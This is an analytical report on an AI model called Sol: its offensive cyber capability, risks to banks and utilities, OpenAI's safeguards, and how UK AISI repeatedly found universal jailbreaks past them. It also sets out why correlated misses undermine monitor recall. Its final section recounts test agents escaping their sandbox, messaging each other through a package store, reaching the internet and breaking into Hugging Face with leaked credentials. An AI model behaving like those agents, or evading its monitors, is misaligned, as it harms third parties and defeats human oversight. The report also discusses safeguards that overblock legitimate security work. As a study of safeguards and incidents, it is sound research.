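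UK AISI's July conclusion set a minimum for Sol's ability but left the upper limit open. Zero Energy provides some evidence about that limit, suggesting that Sol can't compromise a modern, carefully designed network, at least when it works alone. The institute noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve results.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out alongside the Zero Energy results. Its title refers to the Astra models' advance, not to Sol.

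### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI based the Critical rating mainly on GPT-6 Astra's attacks on individual products, a browser and an operating system. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also mentions Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, where Sol scored 73.5%.

Those findings relate to the first condition for Critical, which concerns zero-day exploits. Zero Energy is closer to the second, which concerns new attack strategies against hardened targets. AISI reports that both Astra models found their way through the network without human help.

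Zero Energy may not have been hardened enough to satisfy the second condition, because it lacked some protections and had no one to respond to an intrusion. GPT-6 Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into systems, but in Irregular's later tests of avoiding detection it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. An alert security team might still stop both models.

Sol's results on the ranges do not support a Critical rating. The Last Ones was weakly defended and had a planted attack route, so completing it did not require devising a new strategy or breaking into a hardened target. The results also do not show that Sol met the part of the High definition that concerns whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Doing Life was closer to that description, but Sol did not finish it. The flaws that Sol found and exploited in real products are better evidence for its High rating.

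## The concern about banks, utilities and other sectors with old, connected systems

UK AISI's finding that Sol could attack small, poorly defended company networks matters more if important organisations run networks like that. On 8 July, the day before the launch, Reuters reported that unnamed experts were worried about sectors with "complex, interconnected and often decades-old technology systems". They said cutting-edge AI models could "dramatically accelerate sophisticated cyberattacks" in those sectors, according to the version of the story in Allwork.Space's *OpenAI To Launch GPT-5.6 With Stronger AI Agent Capabilities After Security Delay* (2026).

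### Where the worry came from

The sentence was part of a background paragraph about advanced American and Chinese models in general. It was not a judgement on Sol, although it appeared in a story about Sol's launch. It did not come from the government either, since the White House and the Commerce Department had not answered Reuters' request for comment.

The concern began in April with banks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Six days after Anthropic announced the model, Reuters' *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026) quoted several experts on the risk. TJ Marlin said that banks combine modern tools with decades-old software and that Mythos could look for flaws across all of it. He runs Guardrail Technologies, which sells protection against AI risks, so he had an interest in raising the alarm. Costin Raiu, co-founder of the security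 firm TLPBLACK, thought such a model "would have a field day finding exploits" in certain IBM systems. Naresh Raheja, a consultant who used to work for a US bank regulator, pointed out that many banks buy the same products from the same suppliers, which is true however good the model is.

*Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, by Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, and Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) later attributed the concern to unnamed "cybersecurity experts". In May, S&P Global also cited banks' fragmented and sometimes decades-old systems. All three pieces were about Mythos. By July, Reuters had extended the concern from banks to "sectors" and from Mythos to "cutting-edge AI models", but it offered no evidence about Sol.

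Reports on why officials were worried about Sol itself were vaguer, and none of the three cited here mentioned banks or utilities. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9* mentioned concern about the ability of GPT-5.6 and Mythos to find vulnerabilities, and Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* described threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse". ABC News came closest to naming a target, tracing officials' concern to Anthropic's warning that hackers could use Mythos to threaten critical computer networks around the world.

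There is one circumstantial link between banks and the request to OpenAI. American, Canadian and British officials met leading bankers in April to discuss Mythos, and the US Treasury planned further meetings. Altman later named the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, among the officials he had dealt with over Sol. Those talks could therefore plausibly have covered banks.

### What the authorities said

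On 22 June, two days before Altman told his staff about the limited release, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six officials signed the warning, including the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. Trump's executive order had just put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models count as "covered". The warning is therefore a useful guide to the US government's thinking that week, although it is not about Sol.

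The officials wrote that AI was shortening the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it, and that they expected major change within months. Among the weaknesses of older organisations, they singled out slow patching, especially of "operational systems with long update cycles", and software that its maker no longer supports, which they called an easy target and a strategic liability. They advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need outside connections, limit who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

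The agencies named no model, company or sector in their statement, and gave no test results or cases. Two days later, PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026) reported the warning and described banks as "in the crosshairs", a link the trade publication made itself. The statement carries weight because the agencies have access to secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check.

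The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, raised its cyber risk rating from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its announcement, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The Bank of England reported on the same subject that day, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

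The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) covers general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber operations. Sol fits that description, although the board named no model. The board wrote that such models can carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems". Sol can do this on UK AISI's easier simulated network, but not against the hardened products and networks it failed to break into.

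The board also expected criminals and hostile states to obtain models as strong as those "currently deployed in controlled defensive settings", which at the time described Anthropic's Mythos models. It said this could happen through leaks, theft, independent development or open access. If Sol was as capable as Mythos, selling it to the public would give attackers that capability sooner, unless OpenAI's safeguards stopped them. The board did not make this argument about Sol, but it is the most direct connection between the warning and the government's request.

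Concern grew after the launch. In a letter published at the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers and central bankers that AI cyber risk was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Bailey wanted firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once. By then several AI models had attacked outside systems during tests, so the letter is poor evidence of what officials believed in June.

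### How an attack on a bank could spread

A bank's core system is the software that keeps account balances and records every payment. If someone finds a serious flaw in it, the bank can't install an update overnight. Staff have to confirm the problem, test the fix, install it without interrupting payments, and show regulators that they handled it properly. They test carefully because a faulty update, like an attack, can stop payments.

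This process relies on attackers being slow too. According to the European Systemic Risk Board, experts used to need days or weeks to turn a vulnerability into a usable exploit, while a model can do it in minutes or hours. If a bank takes 30 days to test and install a fix, and attackers take 21 days to work out an exploit from it, the bank is exposed for nine days. If a model builds the exploit in five hours, as Sol did in one of Irregular's tests, the bank is exposed for almost the whole 30 days.

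The number of flaws is a separate problem. If a bank can test ten critical fixes a month and AI tools cause 25 to arrive each month, 60 will be waiting after four months. The bank must then leave known flaws open or test less thoroughly and risk an outage. The ESRB warned of this choice, which can arise even without an attack. In May, American banks with access to Mythos were already rushing to repair scores of weaknesses, and Reuters reported that the work might disrupt services for customers. PYMNTS reported that Japanese banks were considering shutting services down as a precaution.

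Reuters noted in April that many banks use the same few products to sign up customers, check their identities and handle transactions. An exploit for one of these products might therefore work at dozens of banks.

The damage can then spread through payments to banks that nobody has attacked. If Bank A can't pay Bank B, Bank B may be unable to pay Bank C. Customers who don't know which banks are safe may try to withdraw their money from all of them. Small banks are a particular worry because they have fewer specialists. The European Systemic Risk Board thought the least prepared firm could endanger the rest. Large American banks had been sharing what they learned from Mythos so that smaller ones could prepare.

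### How an attack on a utility would differ

An industrial control system consists of the computers that run physical equipment, such as a water company's pumps and valves. A controller may stay in place for twenty years, and updating it may mean stopping the pumps. The Five Eyes officials were referring to these long update cycles.

Many controllers also carry out commands without checking who sent them. Engineers designed the older industrial protocols, the rules these machines use to communicate, for networks with no outside connections. Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common, has no login or password in its original form. An intruder who reaches the controllers' network can therefore stop a pump with the same command the operator would use, without needing to find a vulnerability in the controller.

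An intruder still has to reach the controllers. Companies often connect them to the office network so that managers can see readings and suppliers can do maintenance remotely. An attacker could trick an office worker into opening a file, search the network for a maintenance password, and use it to reach the controllers. If the staff monitor water pressure but not logins, they may notice nothing until the pumps stop. Causing lasting damage is harder, because the attacker has to know what each valve does and which safety devices will intervene.

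In this example, the ability to move through a network matters more than the ability to write exploits. The tests on simulated networks are therefore a better guide to the danger for utilities, while the exploit tests are more relevant to flaws in banks' software.

### OpenAI's three worst cases

OpenAI took the threat to such sectors seriously enough to build its safeguards around it. In the launch card, OpenAI listed three kinds of attack that could qualify as catastrophic:

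- an intrusion into industrial control systems;
- a "wormable" flaw in widely used software, meaning one that lets each infected machine infect others without anyone clicking on anything;
- a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems.

The theft of a few billion dollars in the banking scenario would fall far below the hundreds of billions in damage that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. The scenario makes more sense if the theft also set off the chain of missed payments and lost confidence that the ESRB described.

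OpenAI argued that attackers could not yet carry out any of the three. Its examples of attackers were mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal organisations, which lack some of the technical skill, staff time, hardware and money needed to succeed without being caught. It conceded that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had both become much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities over long periods, possibly at scale against targets that are not hardened. But it called these gains "broad but shallow" and thought they would not necessarily remove the obstacles, especially against hardened targets.

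The argument is strongest for equipment, which a model can't supply. To rehearse an attack on a power station, a group may have to buy the same controllers and learn how the plant works. The argument is weaker for skill, time and money, because a capable model reduces the need for them. Searchlight Cyber's attack on WordPress cost about $25 and took Sol just over ten hours.

OpenAI's emphasis on hardened targets also leaves a gap, because some critical targets are not hardened. A water company, for example, might have twenty-year-old controllers and nobody checking the logs. The "shallow" skills that OpenAI conceded the model has might be enough to attack it. OpenAI partly allowed for this by designing its safeguards to stop people of moderate skill and few resources who try the same attack on many weakly defended targets, hoping that some attempts succeed, as well as the three worst cases.

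OpenAI's examples do not include the most capable foreign intelligence services, presumably because they already have the people and equipment. This is in some tension with the concern about Russia and China that Holmberg reported. If OpenAI was right about which attackers lack those resources, Sol would help a mid-sized criminal group more than it would help Russia or China.

### How the worry fits the test results

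Sol did best in conditions like those of an old, neglected network. It usually completed UK AISI's weakly defended company network but never completed Doing Life, where the builders had switched off outdated protocols. Organisations with old equipment often can't do this, because the equipment needs those protocols. The results lend some support to the concern about these sectors, though the extra defences may not be what stopped Sol.

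In ExploitGym tests of two other models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, most of the exploits failed once researchers turned on standard defences. Programs written before these defences became common may lack them and so be easier to exploit than a current browser.

Old software may also be harder for a model to attack in some ways. Most of the exploit tests gave Sol the source code, but the code for a bank's core system is usually private. Sol has probably also seen far less code for old mainframes than for web browsers and Linux. An attacker could avoid these problems by stealing an employee's login, but large banks employ people to detect such intrusions, and Irregular found that Sol was not good at staying hidden. UK AISI's conclusion about weak security therefore fits a small utility or bank better than a large international bank.

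There is little direct evidence about this concern. OpenAI, UK AISI and Irregular named browsers, phones, databases, routers and company networks among the things Sol attacked, but not a bank's core system. The most relevant comparison for utilities would be UK AISI's Cooling Tower range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but the launch card gives no result for Sol on it.

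Even if this concern is right, it does not clearly justify treating Sol differently from GPT-5.5, because attackers have less need for the best model when their targets are weaker. OpenAI described the two models' gains together.

Sol's greater reliability is the best reason to distinguish it from GPT-5.5. Suppose a criminal group attacks 1,000 small organisations whose networks all resemble UK AISI's easier cyber range. At the success rates the institute measured, the group would break into about 200 networks with GPT-5.5 and about 700 with Sol. Those rates are uncertain, and real networks vary widely, but an attacker who tries many targets once each gains more from a reliable model than one who can keep retrying a single target.

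A short delay could do little for the old systems. The European Central Bank gave the largest banks it supervises until 31 October just to produce a plan, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) expected the defensive benefits of AI to arrive over several years. Sol's preview lasted 13 days. The preview could have helped if the approved customers had used Sol to find flaws in banking or industrial software, but OpenAI did not name those customers. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI said that all the early partners were American. The ESRB had warned that limiting access to certain kinds of institution or certain countries would help fragment the EU's single market in finance. For a small utility or a European bank, the main possible benefit of the delay was that it gave OpenAI time to strengthen Sol's safeguards.

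## What OpenAI changed before the public launch, and how the safeguards held up

Unlike most testers, customers who bought Sol on 9 July got it with the safeguards on, which limited how much of its hacking skill an ordinary attacker could use. The unnamed source who spoke to Axios said the safeguards also mattered to officials.

### The path of a suspicious request

In the launch card, OpenAI allows ordinary users to study security, debug code and look for vulnerabilities when a person leads the work. It prohibits malicious uses, such as spreading advanced malware, and also some research that could be dangerous if misused, such as long automated searches for vulnerabilities and chained attacks on other people's live systems. For example, someone with an ordinary paid account may not give Sol the address of a clinic's appointment website and ask it to find flaws in the site, combine them into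 an attack and copy the patients' records.

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained Sol to refuse prohibited requests, even when the user disguises their purpose. On test conversations taken from real use, Sol scored 98.1% for keeping to the cybersecurity rules, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.5, which would cut the failure rate by about three-quarters. The training seems to have made Sol better at recognising forbidden requests, but when OpenAI attacked both models with elaborate jailbreaks and no other safeguards in place, Sol held up only about as well as GPT-5.5.

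If a user claims to own the clinic and Sol starts to help, two kinds of classifier, small programs that sort material into categories, monitor the conversation. One checks whether the text concerns cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI runs it on all three GPT-5.6 models. The other, new with this release, covers only Sol and Terra and analyses the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates as it produces each word. OpenAI trains this classifier to recognise patterns that tend to come before harmful output. Disguising a request changes its wording, but the model may still produce similar patterns when it begins to write an exploit.

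If the activation classifier finds such a pattern, text stops appearing on the user's screen. A separate reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the safety reasoner, then reads the conversation and decides whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. If it does, the user never sees the rest. Otherwise the text resumes, and the user notices only a delay. OpenAI uses two stages because the classifier is fast enough to check everything but doesn't handle context well, while the reasoning model is slower but better at distinguishing an attacker from a programmer fixing their own site.

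The arrangement also lets OpenAI change its safeguards quickly. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it can update its reasoning-based protections without retraining the classifiers, so it could have made real changes to those protections during the 13-day preview.

Repeated flags can lead OpenAI to review the whole account, first with software and sometimes with a person. One request about a clinic's website may be innocent, but twenty attempts to chain exploits against different clinics are much more suspicious. OpenAI can then monitor the user more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off the advanced cyber abilities or ban the account. A company that builds its own product on Sol can give each customer an identifier, so that OpenAI can act against one customer without affecting the rest.

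### Wider access for verified defenders

The clinic's own security contractor might have a good reason to ask for nearly the same thing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offers verified security workers a version of Sol with fewer restrictions. Individuals prove their identity, and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Members can use Sol to confirm that a reported vulnerability is real, take malware apart, write rules for detecting intruders and check that a fix works, all on systems they have permission to test. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

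Attackers have reason to steal trusted accounts because these accounts have fewer restrictions. At launch, OpenAI told individual members to turn on its Advanced Account Security with hardware-backed passkeys by 1 September. These passkeys are login credentials held on a physical device, and a fake login page cannot capture them. Members who did not comply would return to ordinary, more restricted access.

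This tightened an existing rule. Neowin had reported that individuals using OpenAI's most permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI also announced further limits on "high-risk entities" and on access from "high-risk jurisdictions", but did not name the entities or jurisdictions.

### What changed between 26 June and 9 July

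OpenAI published the preview card and the launch card 13 days apart, and much of their material on safeguards is identical. The table below also draws on the accompanying announcements.

| | Preview, 26 June | Launch, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifiers and safety reasoner | in place | in place, with the same description |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | over 700,000 GPU-hours | the same figure |
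| Harmful cyber cases caught, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Caught from the user's prompt | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Caught from the model's output | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Strictness | a warning that honest users may meet blocks and delays | "roughly ten times more" potentially harmful activity blocked than with previous models |
| Option to retry on a weaker model | no mention | yes, in ChatGPT and Codex |
| Passkeys for trusted individuals | no mention | by 1 September |
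| High-risk entities and places | no mention | further limits, without details |
| Outside attacks on the safeguards | a mention, without results | results from four private teams and UK AISI |
| OpenAI's internal verdict | safeguards sufficient for the preview | safeguards sufficient for general release |

The most compute-intensive testing was finished before the preview began. It took 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 AI chip nonstop for about 80 years. OpenAI had promised to continue testing during the preview, but the figure did not go up.

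The monitoring system's *recall*, the share of harmful cases it catches, was 80.6% in OpenAI's test, so it missed about one in five. OpenAI made the test hard on purpose, using borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from its own investigators and invented examples of rarer misuse. The system probably catches a higher share of blatant requests. The one-point fall between the cards means little, because OpenAI does not say how many examples it used, and with a thousand, chance alone could easily move the result by a point.

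To block ten times more activity with recall almost unchanged, OpenAI probably widened what it blocks much more than it improved its ability to recognise an attack. The company reports that its reasoning monitor performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. If the older system also caught about 80% of harmful cases, catching the rest would raise the number of blocks by only a quarter. Most of a tenfold increase would have to come from activity that the older rules allowed.

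It is also unclear from the claim when OpenAI introduced the strict setting. The company compared Sol's launch settings with those of previous models, not with those of the preview, so the setting may have been on since 26 June even though OpenAI only announced it in July. OpenAI also didn't explain what it counted as "potentially harmful".

OpenAI changed the wording of its case for selling Sol between the preview card and the launch card. In the preview card, it argued that broad access did more good than harm because models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at "exploiting those vulnerabilities in real attacks". In the same passage of the launch card, it wrote that they were better at this than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

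The new version is a weaker claim, since it could still be true of a model that attacks weak targets well, or hardened ones with a person's help. It is also more consistent with UK AISI's finding, which OpenAI first published in the same card, that Sol could attack small, poorly defended company networks. The launch card's introduction still has the older wording, so OpenAI may have revised the passage for accuracy without meaning to change its position.

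### Altman's "many changes"

On launch day, after the administration had cleared the release, Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (unofficial transcript, CNBC, 2026). According to The Star's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making 'many changes'* (2026), he also said that the officials had tested the model and flagged concerns.

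Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI was expected to resolve those concerns. It also named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials Altman had dealt with. Cairncross's office was one of the two that had reportedly asked for the delay. Altman said that a company offering broad access to powerful models has to be sure its safety claims are right, or the public will soon become uneasy.

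He did not list the changes, as Smillie noted, and neither did OpenAI. Nothing on the public record ties a particular change to a demand from the US government. The launch announcement credits expert organisations and trusted partners with helping strengthen the safeguards during the preview, and does not mention any request from US officials. In the launch card, OpenAI attributes specific improvements to the private testers and to UK AISI, part of the British government. OpenAI added a passage to the card's web version on 3 August, but it concerns automated tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that override the ones a model should follow.

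The change OpenAI most plausibly made before the public launch was stricter blocking. In its June announcement, the company wrote that feedback from the preview would help it "reduce unnecessary blocks and delays" before the wider release. Two weeks later, it launched Sol with a setting that it described as conservative and admitted could get in the way of harmless work. The company may have become more cautious in between.

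Anthropic's experience gave OpenAI a reason to tighten the settings. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the government's restrictions on Fable 5 as a response to a jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the jailbreak with a stricter filter, and the government then lifted the restrictions. OpenAI could have drawn the lesson without anyone in Washington stating it. But UK AISI's jailbreaks would also have been reason enough for the change.

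The limits on high-risk entities and places match the reported worry about hostile states, though a company might also adopt them for ordinary legal reasons. The passkey rule is less likely to have been a response to that worry, because OpenAI had required the underlying account security since 1 June.

A comparison of the two cards may miss some of the changes. Officials had been seeing the model for about a month before the request became public, so OpenAI could have already made changes for them by 26 June. The cards also summarise an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that might help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold how a filter works, but not the general subject of each change, which OpenAI could have given in a sentence.

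Altman credited officials with improvements, but his phrase "many changes" could mean a redesigned filter or a series of small adjustments. That is too vague to show that the government's review made Sol safer. He also had something to gain from making the officials' involvement look useful, and he told CNBC that he expected the next release to go "much smoother".

### How testers got past the safeguards

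OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, each a single method of getting past safeguards that works across many forbidden requests. The company tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Some jailbreaks make a model's work much worse, but this one barely reduced Sol's performance.

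With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the same jailbreak. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the figure fell to 0%. Both results were in the preview card, so OpenAI made the improvement before 26 June. The results show that OpenAI could block an attack it knew about, but they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle attacks it had not found, because the company had adjusted them to stop this one.

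Four private teams attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI gave them far more information than a real attacker would have. They could read the safety reasoner's train of thought and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with all their findings before launch, but did not publish how many jailbreaks they found or how serious these were.

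UK AISI also had this inside view, along with the exact wording of the rules that the safety reasoner applies. It tested Sol over several rounds and reported its findings so that OpenAI could improve the system before the next round. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests. Some let Sol complete long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The institute often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbreaks did not appear to lower Sol's scores on public hacking tests.

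OpenAI reported that it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks by launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. That expectation deserves more weight than the fixes, because OpenAI had also made fixes after earlier rounds, and the institute broke through the safeguards again each time.

OpenAI responded that jailbreaks are an endemic problem for AI models. It had written that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aimed to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. In the launch announcement, it wrote that "there is no such thing as perfect security". It promised more work with UK AISI, continuous automated testing and a rapid process for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks, and it already paid outside researchers who reported flaws.

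This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expected perfect safeguards, but the results were poor by OpenAI's own standard of considerable time. A few hours is not long for a criminal group, let alone an intelligence service. The best defence of the safeguards is that the institute had help no criminal would get. It could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought to learn why an attempt failed and what to change, while an ordinary user sees only that the answer has stopped.

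How much this help mattered is unknown. UK AISI could measure it by timing an equally skilled team that has only an ordinary account, but OpenAI has published no such test. Such a team would also face account reviews, because finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts. OpenAI does not say whether those reviews would have stopped the institute's testers before they succeeded. But real attackers are far more numerous, have no deadline, and can share a working method.

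The Decoder reported that UK AISI had also broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, taking six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The institute did test Sol's improved system repeatedly. The results give no sign that Sol took longer to break than GPT-5.5, although differences in access and method could hide an improvement.

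Seven months before Sol's launch, Xander Davies of UK AISI reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), that the institute could jailbreak every leading model it had tested. The time this took varied enormously, and for some models it had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies credited the gains to companies' work on safeguards, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

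If the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Sol both fail after several hours of skilled work, the attacker who breaks Sol's safeguards gets the better tool. That supports the concern about Sol in particular, because a stronger model needs stronger safeguards to keep the danger the same. But the extra danger is only as large as the gap in ability between the two models, which was large on exploit tests and small on Irregular's tests of real products.

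UK AISI's jailbreaks of Sol worked across many requests and through long tasks, so they appear more serious than the jailbreak that led the Commerce Department to act against Fable 5. The administration still cleared Sol. Officials may have relaxed their standard after the dispute with Anthropic, or OpenAI's fixes may have satisfied them. It is not publicly known whether they had seen the British results.

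### Why a universal jailbreak defeats repeated checks

OpenAI also argued that imperfect filters might be enough. It wrote that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if the attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each one, the quality of the model's work falls and the cost rises exponentially. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about tricks that work for a single task.

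The recall figure can show how powerful this would be under ideal conditions. Suppose the attack on the clinic takes ten steps, and the monitoring system has an 80.6% chance of catching each one, regardless of what happened at the others. It would miss a given step 19.4% of the time. The chance of missing three in a row would be 0.194³, or about one in 137, and the chance of missing all ten would be 0.194¹⁰, or about one in 13 million, so the system would almost certainly catch at least one step of the attack.

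The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but a universal jailbreak gives them a common cause. If the jailbreak gets past the safety reasoner at the first step, it will probably get past it at the second, because the same reasoner applies the same rules both times.

How much this helps them depends on how reliable the jailbreak is. The table shows the chance of finishing an attack without being blocked once, using invented jailbreak success rates.

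| Chance that one step gets through | All of 10 steps | All of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4%, with no jailbreak | 1 in 13 million | practically none |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

OpenAI's argument still has some merit here. A jailbreak that works 95% of the time is good enough for a short attack but would almost never get through a hundred steps without a block. However, some of UK AISI's best jailbreaks got Sol through long tasks, which suggests that they were more reliable than that or that an occasional block did little to hinder them.

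Misses can also be correlated when nobody uses a jailbreak. If the system always misses one kind of attack, which makes up 19.4% of the test, and catches everything else, its recall is still 80.6%. An attacker who chose that kind would get through all ten steps. Someone choosing at random would succeed 19.4% of the time, rather than once in 13 million tries as they would if the misses were independent. The published recall is consistent with either case.

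OpenAI's figures suggest that its two checks tend to miss the same cases. The check on the user's prompt catches 74.9% of harmful cases, the check on the model's output catches 79.8%, and the system as a whole catches 80.6%. If the two checks failed independently, together they would catch about 95% (1 − 0.251 × 0.202). Assuming that OpenAI measured all three rates on the same examples, nearly every case that gets past the output check also gets past the prompt check.

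A block does not necessarily end an attack. If the attacker can rephrase a failed step and try again, a 19.4% success rate means about five tries per step, or 52 tries for ten steps. The number of tries then grows in proportion to the length of the attack, not exponentially. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on account review. About 42 of those 52 tries would be blocked, and that many blocks from one user attacking one website should attract attention. Attackers can respond by spreading the work over many accounts, and OpenAI does not publish how many blocks it tolerates.

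The safeguards should work best against attackers with moderate skill and little money who go after many weak targets, the group OpenAI says it most wants to stop at scale. Few of them could develop a universal jailbreak themselves, but they could copy one. The harm would then depend largely on how quickly OpenAI noticed and fixed it. Sol took just over ten hours to find an attack on WordPress for Searchlight Cyber, so even a fix within a day might come too late to prevent a similar discovery.

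### The cost to legitimate users

Filters that let skilled attackers through can still block many legitimate users. Suppose users send Sol 100,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. At 80.6% recall, OpenAI would block about 81 of the harmful requests. If it also wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless ones, that would add 1,998 blocks, and about 96% of all blocks would fall on legitimate users. The number of harmful requests and the 2% are invented, but the pattern holds whenever harmful requests are rare.

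Nobody outside OpenAI can replace the invented figures with real ones. The company reported that Sol accepted 98.9% of harmless advanced biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but it published no such figure for cybersecurity. Mistakes are probably more common there because attackers and defenders ask for such similar things. Recall was also lower for cybersecurity, at 80.6% compared with 94.8% for biology.

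The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* pointed out that OpenAI had extended safeguards once reserved for its most advanced models to Luna, its cheapest model. Developers choose Luna for speed and high-volume work, so they would notice pauses and refusals more than most users. Engineers checking their own code for vulnerabilities might now face refusals, delays or a review of their account.

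OpenAI acknowledged that overblocking is not only inconvenient but also "creates a security risk of its own", because it can keep defenders from testing and patching their systems while attackers turn to other models and established tools. The company had made a similar objection to the government's delay. That delay lasted 13 days, but OpenAI set no date for relaxing its own strict setting and promised only to keep reducing the effect on harmless work.

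The preview was partly meant to test whether legitimate users could still do their jobs with the safeguards in place. But roughly 20 customers could reveal only some of the problems that millions of people would have. Those customers may not have been typical either, because *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI also offered the approved organisations versions with relaxed safeguards.

The option to retry on a weaker model reduces the inconvenience at little risk, because an attacker who uses it gains only what a less capable model would have provided anyway. The engineer gets an answer but loses Sol's advantage over older models, which may be why they paid for Sol if they are working on a difficult vulnerability.

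Trusted Access is OpenAI's main remedy for people who need that advantage. It suits a security company better than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program and has never had to prove their identity. Even verified defenders had requests refused, and in August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber. The new model completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, far more than standard Sol, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

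## After launch: the Hugging Face break-in and the version for defenders

Twelve days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed that Sol had been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill, hundreds of AI agents (copies of a model, each working on a task with its own computer) had broken into the company's systems, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Some of the agents ran on Sol, but most ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

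### From a sealed test to a live company

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws that OpenAI had also used to score Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. It could fetch software packages only from a store inside OpenAI's network, but in May, agents in training runs had found that they could use the store to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

On 26 June, the day the preview began, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. An alert led staff to the run the next day, but the people on duty advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the day the administration reportedly cleared Sol for release. By 8 July agents had regained internet access through a previously unknown flaw, according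 to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

OpenAI's security staff therefore knew four days before the launch that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the company says the leaders who handled the July alert did not realize this. It is unclear whether the officials then reviewing Sol heard about any of it.

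On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed online, and it shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by exploiting flaws in how the company processes datasets. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of one small part of the system, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI counted 41 server processes in which its agents had run code. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging.

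The break-in did little harm to Hugging Face's customers. The security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to that reconstruction, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or the similar CyberGym. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

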